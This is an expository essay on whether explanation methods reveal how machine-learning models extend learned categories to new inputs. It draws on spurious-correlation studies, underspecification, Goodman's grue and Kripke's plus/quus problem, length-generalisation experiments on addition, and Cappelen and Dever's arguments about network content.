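# Whether explanation methods reveal how a model extends learned categories to new cases

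## Learned categories, new cases and explanation methods

An explanation method is a procedure that produces a human-readable account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. The account may be a heat map laid over a photograph, a list of training examples, a diagram of part of the model's internal workings or a few sentences of English. People use these methods because nobody wrote down the rule a modern model uses to sort tissue samples into tumour and healthy, or requests into harmful and harmless. The model learned the rule from training examples and applies it to cases that were not among them. The extension of a category is all the cases, seen and unseen, that the model puts in it. The basis of extension is whatever in the model's rule, mechanism or training makes it sort new cases as it does. How much explanation methods reveal about that basis is an open question.

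### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one category from a fixed list. To build one, engineers collect examples and label each with the right category. For example, they might label a few thousand photographs "cow" or "camel". A neural network has weights, adjustable numbers (often millions of them) that determine how it turns pixels into an answer. The weights start at random values. Training runs photographs through the network, measures how far its answers are from the labels, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The engineers never define a cow or a camel, so the labels are the only guidance the network gets.

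A network with enough weights could reach a perfect score by storing the photographs, so engineers set aside a random part of the collection before training and test the network on that part. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that this random split gives training and test photographs from the same distribution, meaning that the same processes generated and picked them all. Such inputs are called in-distribution, and inputs that differ systematically from the training data are called out-of-distribution.

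A good held-out score has solid mathematical support as evidence that a model will do well on new data from the same distribution. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) describe three theories of this kind of generalisation. One of them, the theory of probably approximately correct learning, gives conditions under which a model fitted to a random sample will, in most cases, make few errors on new data from the same distribution. Ilievski and colleagues find little theory and no general guarantee for data from other distributions.

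### A cow on a beach

Suppose every cow in the collection stands on grass and every camel on sand. The held-out photographs come from the same collection, so a network that responds to green ground scores as well on them as one that responds to the animal. The two networks would respond differently to a photograph of a cow on a beach. The example comes from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a network learns to tell green landscapes from beige ones.

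Grass is a spurious cue here, a feature that goes with a category in the training data but does not belong to it. Researchers use the word "spurious" in a practical sense. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) documents how often they apply it to correlations that fail to carry over to other data, and Arjovsky and colleagues apply it to correlations that we do not expect to hold in the future as they did in the past. Grass is a good sign of cows in much of the world, but it stops being one when the setting changes. The beach photograph is a diagnostic case, meaning an input on which two rules that both fit the training data give different answers.

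Training can favour such a cue even when a better feature is available. Arjovsky and colleagues show this with three quantities and no pictures. X₁ has variance σ². Y, the quantity to predict, equals X₁ plus random noise, also of variance σ². X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1, so it is a consequence of Y. The linear formula that best predicts Y from the other two is

Ŷ = X₁/(σ² + 1) + σ²X₂/(σ² + 1).

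With σ² = 10, the weight on X₂ is 10/11 and the weight on X₁ is only 1/11. These weights are right as long as the data come from the same source, because X₂ tracks Y closely. If a new setting fixes X₂ at a million, the prediction becomes absurd, while the simpler formula Ŷ = X₁ works as well as before. Grass is like X₂ in this respect, and minimising the training error does not stop a network from relying on it.

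According to the same account, random shuffling makes the problem worse. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Pooling and shuffling the pictures hides that difference.

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example with only a few competing rules. Their training images showed stars only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The two categories could be separated by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A standard network passed the held-out test but did no better than random guessing on new images in which location no longer matched category, which showed that it had been using location. Nothing in the training images favoured shape, an instance of the old philosophical argument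 that a finite set of examples doesn't determine the rule. A preference for simplicity may favour the wrong rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one throughout the training domain and takes less space to write down. For example, if the intended rule accepts any run of zeros followed by an equal run of ones, and the training set contains two such strings, listing them can take less space than stating how to count.

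### How far real models depend on the setting

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran real photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". This example is anecdotal, and the study did not train a network on cows and camels. Its main experiment used automatic wildlife cameras, each fixed in one place, so the background hardly varied between pictures from the same camera. A classifier mislabelled 19% of animal images from the locations it had trained on and 41% from new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animals reduced these errors to 8% and 20%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations with most of the scenery removed, so background cannot be the only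 difference. Lighting and camera angle also differ between sites.

The closest real test of the invented example uses the Waterbirds dataset, which consists of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a standard network only on birds with matching backgrounds and tested it on every combination. It got 68.4% right overall and 33.4% in its worst combination, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on the full dataset, in which 240 of 4,795 pictures show a mismatch, raised the figures to 93.6% and 74.9%. A few exceptions in the training data therefore help a lot, though a wide gap remains between overall accuracy and accuracy in the worst combination. Roder and Schweighofer also tested Qwen3-VL, a general model that takes in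 images and text and answers in text. It reached 86.5% overall and 70.6% in its worst combination when instructed to ignore the background, and did markedly worse without that instruction.

Held-out scores can still be useful outside the distribution. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 trained models and found that under many kinds of shift, models with higher held-out accuracy also have higher accuracy on the shifted data, often in a nearly linear relationship. Accuracy is usually lower on the shifted data, but the ranking of the models stays the same. They also found exceptions. Among models that detected tumour tissue with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at an unseen hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for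 Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that networks with equal held-out scores behaved differently on tests designed to probe their behaviour, even when they differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes such things as the starting weights.

The straight lines may also make the models look better than they are. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard out-of-distribution test sets and found subsets on which the trend reverses, so that models with higher held-out accuracy do worse. Some of these subsets contain more than half of the test set. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the team, explains in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average can be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of the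 new data. A hospital that chose a model by its average performance would not see this.

### Three questions about one photograph

We can ask three questions about the photograph of the cow on the beach: what the model will answer, why it will give that answer, and whether the answer is right. It is easy to answer one of these without answering the others, though people treat them as the same question.

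Suppose the network answers "camel" for a picture of a cow on sand. The answer is wrong, but the output doesn't show why the network gave it. The cause could be the colour of the sand, the absence of green, or the cow's brown coat, and each would lead us to expect something different for a black cow in snow. If the network instead answers "cow", an error count records a success, even if a strip of dune grass at the edge of the frame produced the answer. Whether an answer is right also depends on what people wanted from the category. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is in the eye of the beholder, so inspecting a network cannot reveal it.

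Predicting a model's behavior does not always require explaining it. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They erased an object from each of 100 photographs, left the things that usually appear with it, and asked whether the object was there. They then subtracted the error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture from the error rate for the erased object. The difference measures how strongly a model relies on the scene, and across 18 models it predicted which ones would report absent objects in unedited photographs. A similar measure with pasted words ranked nine other models by how easily a handwritten sticker with the wrong name would mislead them, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. These experiments are easy to run because they need only the models' answers. An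 explanation method that claims to reveal how a model treats new cases has to be judged against them.

### What explanation methods produce

The methods fall into five families, and the beach cow shows what each would deliver.

- Feature attribution gives every part of the input a score, said to measure how much that part contributed to the output. For a photograph the result is a heat map, perhaps with the sand lit up.
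- Influence methods score the training examples by how much each one affected the output. They might return a handful of camel photographs.
- Concept methods search the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, for something a person would recognise, such as "sand" or "hoof".
- Mechanistic methods rely on intervention: researchers change activations on purpose and observe what happens to the output. From many such changes they piece together which parts of the network carry the computation.
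- Explanations in words are sentences, written by the model itself or by a second one, that state a reason: "camel, because the ground is sandy".

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, whether or not it looks plausible. Readers cannot judge faithfulness by eye, since the heat map highlighting the sand would look convincing to anyone who already suspected that the model relied on it. Some explanation methods are themselves trained on examples, so they can also pick up spurious cues. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows this for concept methods. A direction in the activations can very accurately separate pictures with a concept from pictures without it while tracking something that only tends to accompany the concept.

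### Categories that nobody labelled

The categories of cows and camels at least come with a list of labels. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and ratings of its answers. The trained model refuses some requests and answers others, so in effect it has a category of harmful requests, but that category comes from scattered examples and ratings rather than a single list. The category of true statements is even less clearly defined. The training text mixes truths and falsehoods, mostly unmarked, and any distinction the model draws between them is a by-product of predicting text.

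A model that refuses a plain request for burglary instructions may be responding to the request's purpose or to the usual wording of such requests. Presenting the same request as a stage play could help distinguish these explanations, because it keeps the purpose but changes the wording. However, nobody can be sure that the training text contained no such plays, so this version may not be unfamiliar to the model.

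Spurious cues still mislead models after the change of training method. Among older language models, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports that BERT-base lost more than 20% of its accuracy on out-of-distribution tests. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models that combine images and text and had no task labels to rely on. They assembled 124 questions about real pictures in which some feature suggests the wrong answer, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. The best of 15 models got 37.9% right, which is worse than random guessing, while the same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues drew the questions from mistakes made by GPT-4o, one of the 15 models, so the result shows how badly such cues can mislead models but is little guide to how often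 they do. In a later and more controlled test, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a model reported an absent object in 56 to 65% of images that showed only the object's usual context.

Explanations of language models have the same problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers found a feature for refusal in a model's activations on chat-formatted text, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

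### The question and the two claims inside it

The question is whether an explanation of a model's outputs on some inputs identifies the basis on which the model will classify untried inputs, well enough that a person can predict those outputs better with the explanation than without it. Saying that a method "explains the model" can conflate two claims, that the method correctly accounts for an output the model has already produced and that the same account will hold for the next output. The US defence research agency DARPA wrote the hope for the second into its programme on explainable AI.

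Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. In this hypothetical case, all doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, and researchers find a neuron, a single unit of the network, whose activity causes the masculine article "el". They may describe it as a neuron for doctors or for men. Both descriptions fit every translation the model has made so far, and the neuron did cause the article each time. But for a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, only the first description predicts "el".

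## Why training examples leave the rule open

The translation model's past outputs fit "doctor" and "man" equally well. Every learned category has this ambiguity to some degree, because training examples cover only some of the inputs a model may receive. How serious the problem is depends on what we mean by "the basis on which a model classifies", which can refer to three different things.

How a model extends a category to new cases can refer to its input-output function, its algorithm or its training history. The input-output function pairs every possible input with the model's answer. The algorithm is the series of steps by which the model gets from an input to an answer. Two programs can compute the same function by different algorithms. For example, one might decide whether a whole number is even by dividing it by two, and another by looking at its last digit. The training history includes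 the examples, their order, the random starting weights and the training procedure, and it explains how the model came to have its function and algorithm.

If we know the function a model computes, we can predict every answer without knowing how the model arrives at it. We can also work out the function from the algorithm. The complete training history determines the answers too, in principle, since we could rerun the training, but we can predict very little from a summary such as "trained on a million labelled photographs".

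Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, illustrates the difference between function and algorithm with a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers may fit both the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. Testing the network on a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate the two rules, but Budding argues that this would only give us a better description of the network's behaviour. Budding reserves the term "tacit knowledge", as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, for the stronger claim that some structure inside the network causes the behaviour the rule describes. That claim can be wrong even when the rule fits every answer, and it has implications for what happens when someone alters the structure.

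### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose each input has d features, each either present or absent. There are then 2^d possible inputs. A rule for a category assigns yes or no to each input, so there are 2^(2^d) possible rules. After a learner has seen the labels of n different inputs, 2^(2^d − n) rules still fit those labels, because each remaining input could be a yes or a no.

Ten binary features give 1,024 possible inputs. A learner that has seen 1,000 of them, almost 98%, still has 2^24 (16,777,216) rules to choose from, all of which agree on everything it has seen.

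Exactly half of these rules put the next input in the category, so they give no basis for predicting its label. Seeing the label eliminates half of the rules, but those that remain are still evenly split on each of the other 23 inputs. A learner with no preference among rules can therefore only guess about new inputs, however many it has already seen.

Learning works because learners prefer some rules to others. Suppose we know that the category depends on the presence of just one of the ten features. Then only ten rules are possible, and four well-chosen examples are enough to single one out, since four yes-or-no labels can form 16 patterns. That rule gives the answers for the other 1,020 inputs. But our assumption, which ruled out all but ten rules, didn't come from the examples. Machine-learning researchers call such a preference an inductive bias. In a neural network, it comes from the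 network's design and the training procedure, and usually nobody has written it down as a rule. Training may reach only a tiny fraction of the rules that fit the examples, so the huge number of those rules is a poor guide to how much real networks differ.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about predictions in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Choose a future date t. Goodman called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. An emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue. The argument has four steps:

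1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. Since t is still in the future, every one of those emeralds is also grue.
3. If observations support a generalisation simply by being instances of it, then they support "all emeralds are grue" as well as they support "all emeralds are green".
4. The two generalisations disagree about any emerald that nobody examines before t, since it would have to be blue to be grue.

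Few people would conclude that emeralds dug up after t will be blue. The usual response is to reject the assumption in step 3 and look for something that makes "green" a better word for predictions than "grue". One obvious difference is that the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman replied by defining "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before t and to green things otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date.

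Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions. This explains a human habit, but gives little reason to expect the same habit in a learner that starts from pixels and has no history of using our words.

A rule like "grue" can matter in practice. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner in March, and developers train a tumour classifier on scans from January and February. One rule labels a scan "tumour" when it shows a tumour. Another does the same for the old scanner but labels every scan from the new scanner "healthy". The rules agree on every training scan and every scan randomly held out for testing, because all of them came from the old scanner. More test scans from that scanner would not tell the rules apart. A network is unlikely to learn exactly the second rule, but one that relies on a texture found only in the old scanner's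 images could come close to it.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) moves the problem from predictions about the world to the meaning of words. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57; otherwise 5.

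If so, you should have answered 5. Kripke allows that the suggestion is crazy, but asks which fact makes it false. The argument runs as follows:

1. You have done a finite number of additions, and all your answers are correct for both functions.
2. If you meant plus, some fact about you makes that true. The fact must rule out quus, and it must also show why you are justified in answering 125.
3. The sceptic lets you consult every fact about your past behaviour and your mind, and assumes that your memory is perfect. If you still can't find the fact, it does not exist.
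4. None of the candidates does what step 2 requires.
5. So there is no fact about which function you meant. The same reasoning will apply to what you mean today, so there is no fact about that either.

The sceptic doubts whether "plus", as you used it, stood for addition, but does not dispute the arithmetic. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, 125 is certainly the sum of 68 and 57.

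The argument depends mostly on step 4, where the sceptic considers at least ten candidates. One is an instruction you learned, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" you may have meant "quount", which matches counting only for small heaps. Any further instruction that explained "count" would raise the same question. Another candidate is simplicity, since plus is a simpler function than quus. Kripke replies that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any such fact.

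Kripke also considers a machine that adds. A calculator's workings determine what it displays, but they don't settle which function it computes, because a real calculator handles only so many digits and can break down. We can call an output a malfunction only if we know what the designer intended the calculator to compute.

### Dispositions and communities

The best-known reply is that you mean plus because you are disposed to give sums. You were disposed to answer 125 even if nobody asked, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Dispositions cover far more cases than past behaviour does, so they rule out Kripke's original version of quus.

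The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three objections. The first is that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that you would die before reading them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although we have no way of getting it there intact. Similarly, a person might have dispositions about numbers too long to read. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and remain the same kind of glass, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. We can learn little about the dispositions of people with ordinary brains from how someone with such a brain would answer.

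The second objection is that this account would count some mistakes as correct answers. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means plus and gets it wrong. But if Smith's dispositions determine the meaning, then Smith means a function for which 28 is correct. The third objection is that a disposition is a fact about what you would answer, while meaning plus is supposed to determine what you should answer. Philosophers still disagree about whether meaning has to guide people in this way.

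In his own solution, Kripke stops looking for a fact about the individual and looks to the community instead. We may say that Jones means addition by "plus" if Jones's answers agree with ours often enough, especially in easy cases, and if the occasional wrong answer looks like a slip in a familiar procedure. This explains how we use the words "means addition", but it doesn't single out a function that the whole community has in mind. Wright (1984) argues that the community is no better than the lone speaker as a source of objective meaning. The community has also done only finitely many sums, and those fit some version of quus.

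### What the weights settle

Much of this changes when we replace the speaker with a trained image classifier. The classifier accepts pictures of a fixed size, and each pixel has a limited range of values. The number of possible pictures is therefore enormous but finite. None is too large for the classifier to process, and its weights determine its answer to every one. The finitude objection therefore fails for the classifier, and there is a fact about which function it computes.

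Many language models, however, pick each word partly at random, so their function returns probabilities unless someone turns the randomness off. Language models also accept only a limited length of text, so some numbers are too long for them. Boghossian's problem would therefore return if we said that a language model adds all whole numbers, but not if we limited the claim to pairs of numbers up to 50 digits.

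There is usually a fact about how a network will treat a new input, even when we don't know it. We can find out how the network answers 68 + 57 by running it. Simplicity can also count as evidence again, because the competing hypotheses can be right or wrong about that fact. But no one can run every input, and after any number of tests, many hypotheses about the network still agree on all the tested inputs, as they do for Goodman's observer. The weights provide further evidence, which is why we look inside the network.

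A network's weights do not determine which answer is correct. A network that answers 28 to 19 + 19 may be adding badly, or it may be correctly following a rule for addition without carrying. Its calculations are the same either way, and we call the answer a mistake because its developers wanted ordinary sums. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and argue in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that even what a network's categories are about can depend on facts outside the network.

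The weights also don't guarantee that the function has a short description. The ten features in the earlier example allow 2^1024 possible rules. Fewer than 2^1000 descriptions are shorter than 1,000 binary digits, so fewer than one rule in 16 million can have a description that short. Almost all of the rules have no description much shorter than the full table of 1,024 answers.

The weights of an image classifier describe its behavior far more briefly than a table of every possible picture and its label, so a trained network is not a random pick from all such tables. But the weights may run to millions of numbers, which don't help a person predict what the network will do next. A description like "it responds to green ground" is short enough to use, but it may hold for most pictures and fail for the unusual ones that we most want to predict. Researchers have to find out for each network how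 much less accurate a short description is.

### Adding longer numbers

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to language model testing. They treat the training data as the finite history of use and conclude that a good score on a finite set of cases, even unfamiliar ones, does not establish that a model has learned a rule.

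Addition lets them vary the size of the numbers while keeping the rule the same. They trained six models on 50,000 sums each, with numbers up to a certain length, and then tested them on longer ones. An answer counted only if every digit was right. They also tried several aids, which gave a model extra information about the numbers or about which digits belong in the same column. These are some of the results:

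| Model | Longest numbers in training | Aid | Accuracy at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | none | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | separate decoder for numbers | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | none | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | numerical signals added to text | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
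| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | markers for digit columns | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | none | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | numerical signals added to text | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Kripke's plus/quus argument implies that the training sums fit both plus and its rivals, but not that a learner will pick a rival. Barman and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the plus/quus problem predicts this collapse. The argument would still hold if a model added perfectly at every length. The collapse is evidence that these models, trained in this way, did not learn a procedure that works for longer numbers. However, longer numbers require a model to represent more digits as well as add them, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate the two abilities.

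In a side experiment, they used an explanation method called a probe, a simple formula for reading a piece of information from a network's activations. They trained it to find the last digit of the sum inside Llama-3.2-1B. After the model had ordinary training on addition, the probe was right 12.7% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. After training with numerical signals, it was right 84.8% of the time. The improved model had trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, but it got only 26.7% of sums right when the numbers were one or two digits longer, and 0.1% when they were three or four digits longer. The probe used numbers below 1,000, so although it found real information about those sums, its accuracy did not show how well the model would add 18-digit numbers.

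### Replies to the challenge

Barman and colleagues consider several possible solutions, including an appeal to dispositions. They accept that training gives a model something like a disposition, which also applies to inputs it has never seen. They object that we still cannot know whether it is a plus or a quus disposition, and that we have no justification for assuming that new inputs will resemble the old ones. This objection combines two different doubts. If we don't know which disposition the model has, we can test it on the inputs in question, as they did with longer numbers. If we doubt whether the disposition is the right one, further tests cannot help until someone has said what the right answers are. This is easy for addition, which is why addition makes a good test case, but it may be the hardest part for a category such as "harmful request".

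Barman and colleagues are also sceptical about inductive biases. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can in theory carry out any computation, but they point out that this shows what someone could program a transformer to do, not what it will learn from examples. They are right, but their own results show how much inductive biases matter. Adding column markers, which contain no instructions for adding or carrying, raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the longest sums from zero to 34.2%, and Barman and colleagues credit the bias with most of this improvement. The training sums were compatible with many ways of continuing, and the markers made a better one more likely. A bias can thus answer the practical question of which rule a network will learn, although none of those they tried secured the intended rule at every length.

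A third reply comes from the theory of learning in the limit, which studies learners that can revise their guesses as more examples arrive. Such a learner can assume that every number in an endless sequence is positive and change its mind at the first negative one, so it needs at most one revision to reach the right answer and keep it. Barman and colleagues respond that this assumes "positive" keeps the same meaning as the sequence grows, which Kripke's sceptic disputes. A simpler problem is that until a negative number appears, anyone relying on the learner can't tell whether one will.

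Finally, they discuss Kripke's appeal to the community. They argue that people correct one another continually, while a model at test time is given a fixed list of questions and answers. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, since developers often retrain models after users complain. They argue more convincingly that a community's practice can determine which answer is correct without showing what in the speaker, or the model, produces it.

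### Knowing a formula and using it

Barman and colleagues propose to test separately whether a model can form a general rule and whether it can apply one. They took 214 school problems, such as one about a woman who collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model first had to produce a formula for the problem, which for the eggs is (a − b − c)d. It then had to apply its own formula to a problem with the same structure but a different story and numbers, such as one about a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks. For comparison, it also solved the new problem directly.

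They ran ten open-weight models and switched off the Qwen3 models' step-by-step thinking mode. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the problems directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to produce a formula and apply it.

Larger numbers widened the gap between producing the right formula and getting the right answer. Qwen3-32B produced the right formula for 191 problems and answered 181 of them correctly. When the largest number in each problem had 13 digits, it answered 90 of 191. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, though it still produced the right formula in more than 85% of cases. These drops probably reflect difficulty with long arithmetic more than with abstraction. On the 13-digit problems, Qwen3-32B scored about the same with its formula (43.5%) as with the same list of quantities but no formula (45.3%). People who understand a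 formula also make mistakes when they multiply 13-digit numbers in their heads.

Another test compared a model's correct answers with the steps it wrote down. The prompt spelled out a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked the model to record each step before giving the sum. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those came with a correct record. For 55,900 + 40,560, it gave the correct total, 96,460, below a record that led to 100,000. Over all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of the steps it had written, so it must usually have found the answer some other way. The correct sums therefore didn't show that the model had followed the procedure in the prompt, and the written steps would usually have predicted the wrong totals.

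### Models that score the same

The two Qwen models, which score the same on one test and 15 points apart on another, are a practical example of the counting argument. However, they differ in size, so we would expect them to differ in ability. D'Amour and colleagues give a stricter example by comparing networks, some of which differed only in the random seed. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways that matter.

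They illustrate the idea with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infectious person infects others and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. In the early days, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, so the early curves look the same. But at the peak, about 23% of the population is infectious in the first case and about 40% in the second. Both settings are reasonable, unlike a contrived rule such as quus, and more precise counts from the same early days would hardly help to choose between them.

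Only experiments can show how much real networks differ after training. Miller and colleagues found that models' held-out accuracy often predicts their ranking on shifted data, which suggests that training frequently leads to similar behaviour. Their tumour detectors were an exception. Victoria Li and colleagues also found that small models trained on the same task of judging strings of brackets followed different rules on new strings.

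Differences between seeds limit how much a description of training can explain. Suppose a hospital knows which slides its tumour detector learned from, how the developers labelled them and what code they ran. A second detector trained the same way with a different seed could still disagree with the first about slides from another hospital. To predict which detector will fail there, the hospital has to test both on such slides or find a relevant difference in their weights.

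## Whether a category's content lies inside the network

In philosophy, the content of a word, thought or signal is what it is about. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that we cannot find a network's content by studying its computation, and that much research on explaining AI has therefore looked in the wrong place. If so, a hospital could not learn what the label "tumour" means in each of two tumour detectors by inspecting their weights. Even if they are right about content, inspecting a network might still show how it will classify new cases.

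### Reasons, content and history

Their main example is Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. When she asks why, the bank shows her the network's ten layers and roughly 150,000 connections, and lets her watch the calculation. She points to a neuron whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her credit, but the bank has no answer.

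The argument starts from the premise that reasons need content. "Lucie pays her cards late" can justify a refusal because it is about her payments. The number 13,483 can't justify anything until someone establishes what it is about. The verdict needs content too, or there would be nothing to justify. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that this premise is controversial, since some philosophers hold that certain reasons are facts, which don't represent anything.

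A larger difficulty is that a "why" question can also be about a cause. They give the example of a tax on sugary drinks. Child obesity may be a good reason for the tax, but the government may have introduced it because legislators owned shares in bottled-water companies. Someone who wants to predict the next vote needs to know about the shares. Similarly, if dune grass at the edge of a photograph made a network output "cow", the grass explains the output whether or not anything in the network is about grass.

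The next premise is externalism, the view that content depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke's example is a person who has heard the name "Richard Feynman" and knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist. The person can still talk about Feynman, because a chain of speakers leads back to the parents who named him. Cappelen and Dever compare content with the value of money. Studying a coin's atoms couldn't reveal why it is valuable, because its value depends on what people do with it.

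Cappelen and Dever suggest that training labels fix what SmartCredit's output is about, much as naming a thing fixes what its name refers to. The output is about high risk because people labelled old cases "high risk" and training rewarded the network for matching those labels. A state's function can also help determine what it represents. But external facts such as training history and function can leave more than one category open. Suppose a programmer labels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, "high risk" by mistake. The network's category might then be "high risk", which the programmer intended, or "high risk or one of A, B and C", which fits the labels. Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem about function. If every small, dark, flying thing around a frog is a fly, the frog's evolution does not settle whether it represents flies or small, dark, flying things. When several interpretations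 fit, Cappelen and Dever would choose the one that gives the system's users the most knowledge.

They conclude that content "cannot be found by looking at the internal computational structure". Earlier in the book, they more cautiously allow that internal states may partly determine content. They also describe a short program that tries to divide 5,009 by every smaller number from 2 upwards and reports a prime when none of them divides it exactly. They say the program's computation does explain why its output is about primes. Their argument therefore shows that inspection may not be enough to establish content, though it may still help.

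### The stop sign detector

StopSignDetector is an imaginary network that examines pictures from a car's camera and blinks a red light. If the detector is reliable, we could treat the light as evidence of a stop sign without attributing any content to the network. Cappelen and Dever ask what entitles us to call it a reliable detector of stop signs. The network responds to some structural property of the pictures, which they call S and which is probably too complicated for anyone to grasp. Most of the training pictures with stop signs had S and most of the others lacked it, but that does not show that the next picture of a stop sign will have S.

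They support this with adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to change a network's answer. A few pieces of coloured tape or a layer of noise that people can't see may be enough. If such a change stops the light from blinking at a stop sign, then a stop sign can lack S. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained from different random seeds can disagree. Cappelen and Dever infer from disagreements of this kind that networks trained on the same pictures can detect different properties, and that these properties could be radically different even if the networks have rarely given different answers so far.

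A good held-out score is a reason to rely on the detector in new cases from the same distribution as the training data, so they go too far when they call the match between S and stop signs a coincidence that gives us no reason to rely on it in new cases. Their worry applies mainly to other inputs, such as altered signs or roads in another country.

S may also be a useful property that people don't happen to use. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes four kinds of feature that could help a network tell sweaters from shoes:

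- features that define the category, such as the shape of a sweater
- cues that people also use, such as shoelaces
- reliable cues that people do not use, such as a texture typical of sweaters
- spurious features of the particular dataset, such as the background.

Freiesleben draws on work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), which indicates that networks learn reliable cues that people do not use, and that these cues often work on natural images outside the training set. Adversarial images may therefore also fool a network by disturbing a cue that is predictive but means nothing to people. In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner discussed what such cues might tell us about natural kinds, the categories that exist in the world whatever people's purposes. Researchers do not yet know what these cues are or whether people could ever understand them.

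If S is a feature of this kind, the detector could work well on ordinary roads and still fail when someone adds invisible noise to a picture. The explanation "it responds to red octagons" would predict most of the detector's answers, but not its answer to the altered picture. A better explanation would have to describe something we have no word for.

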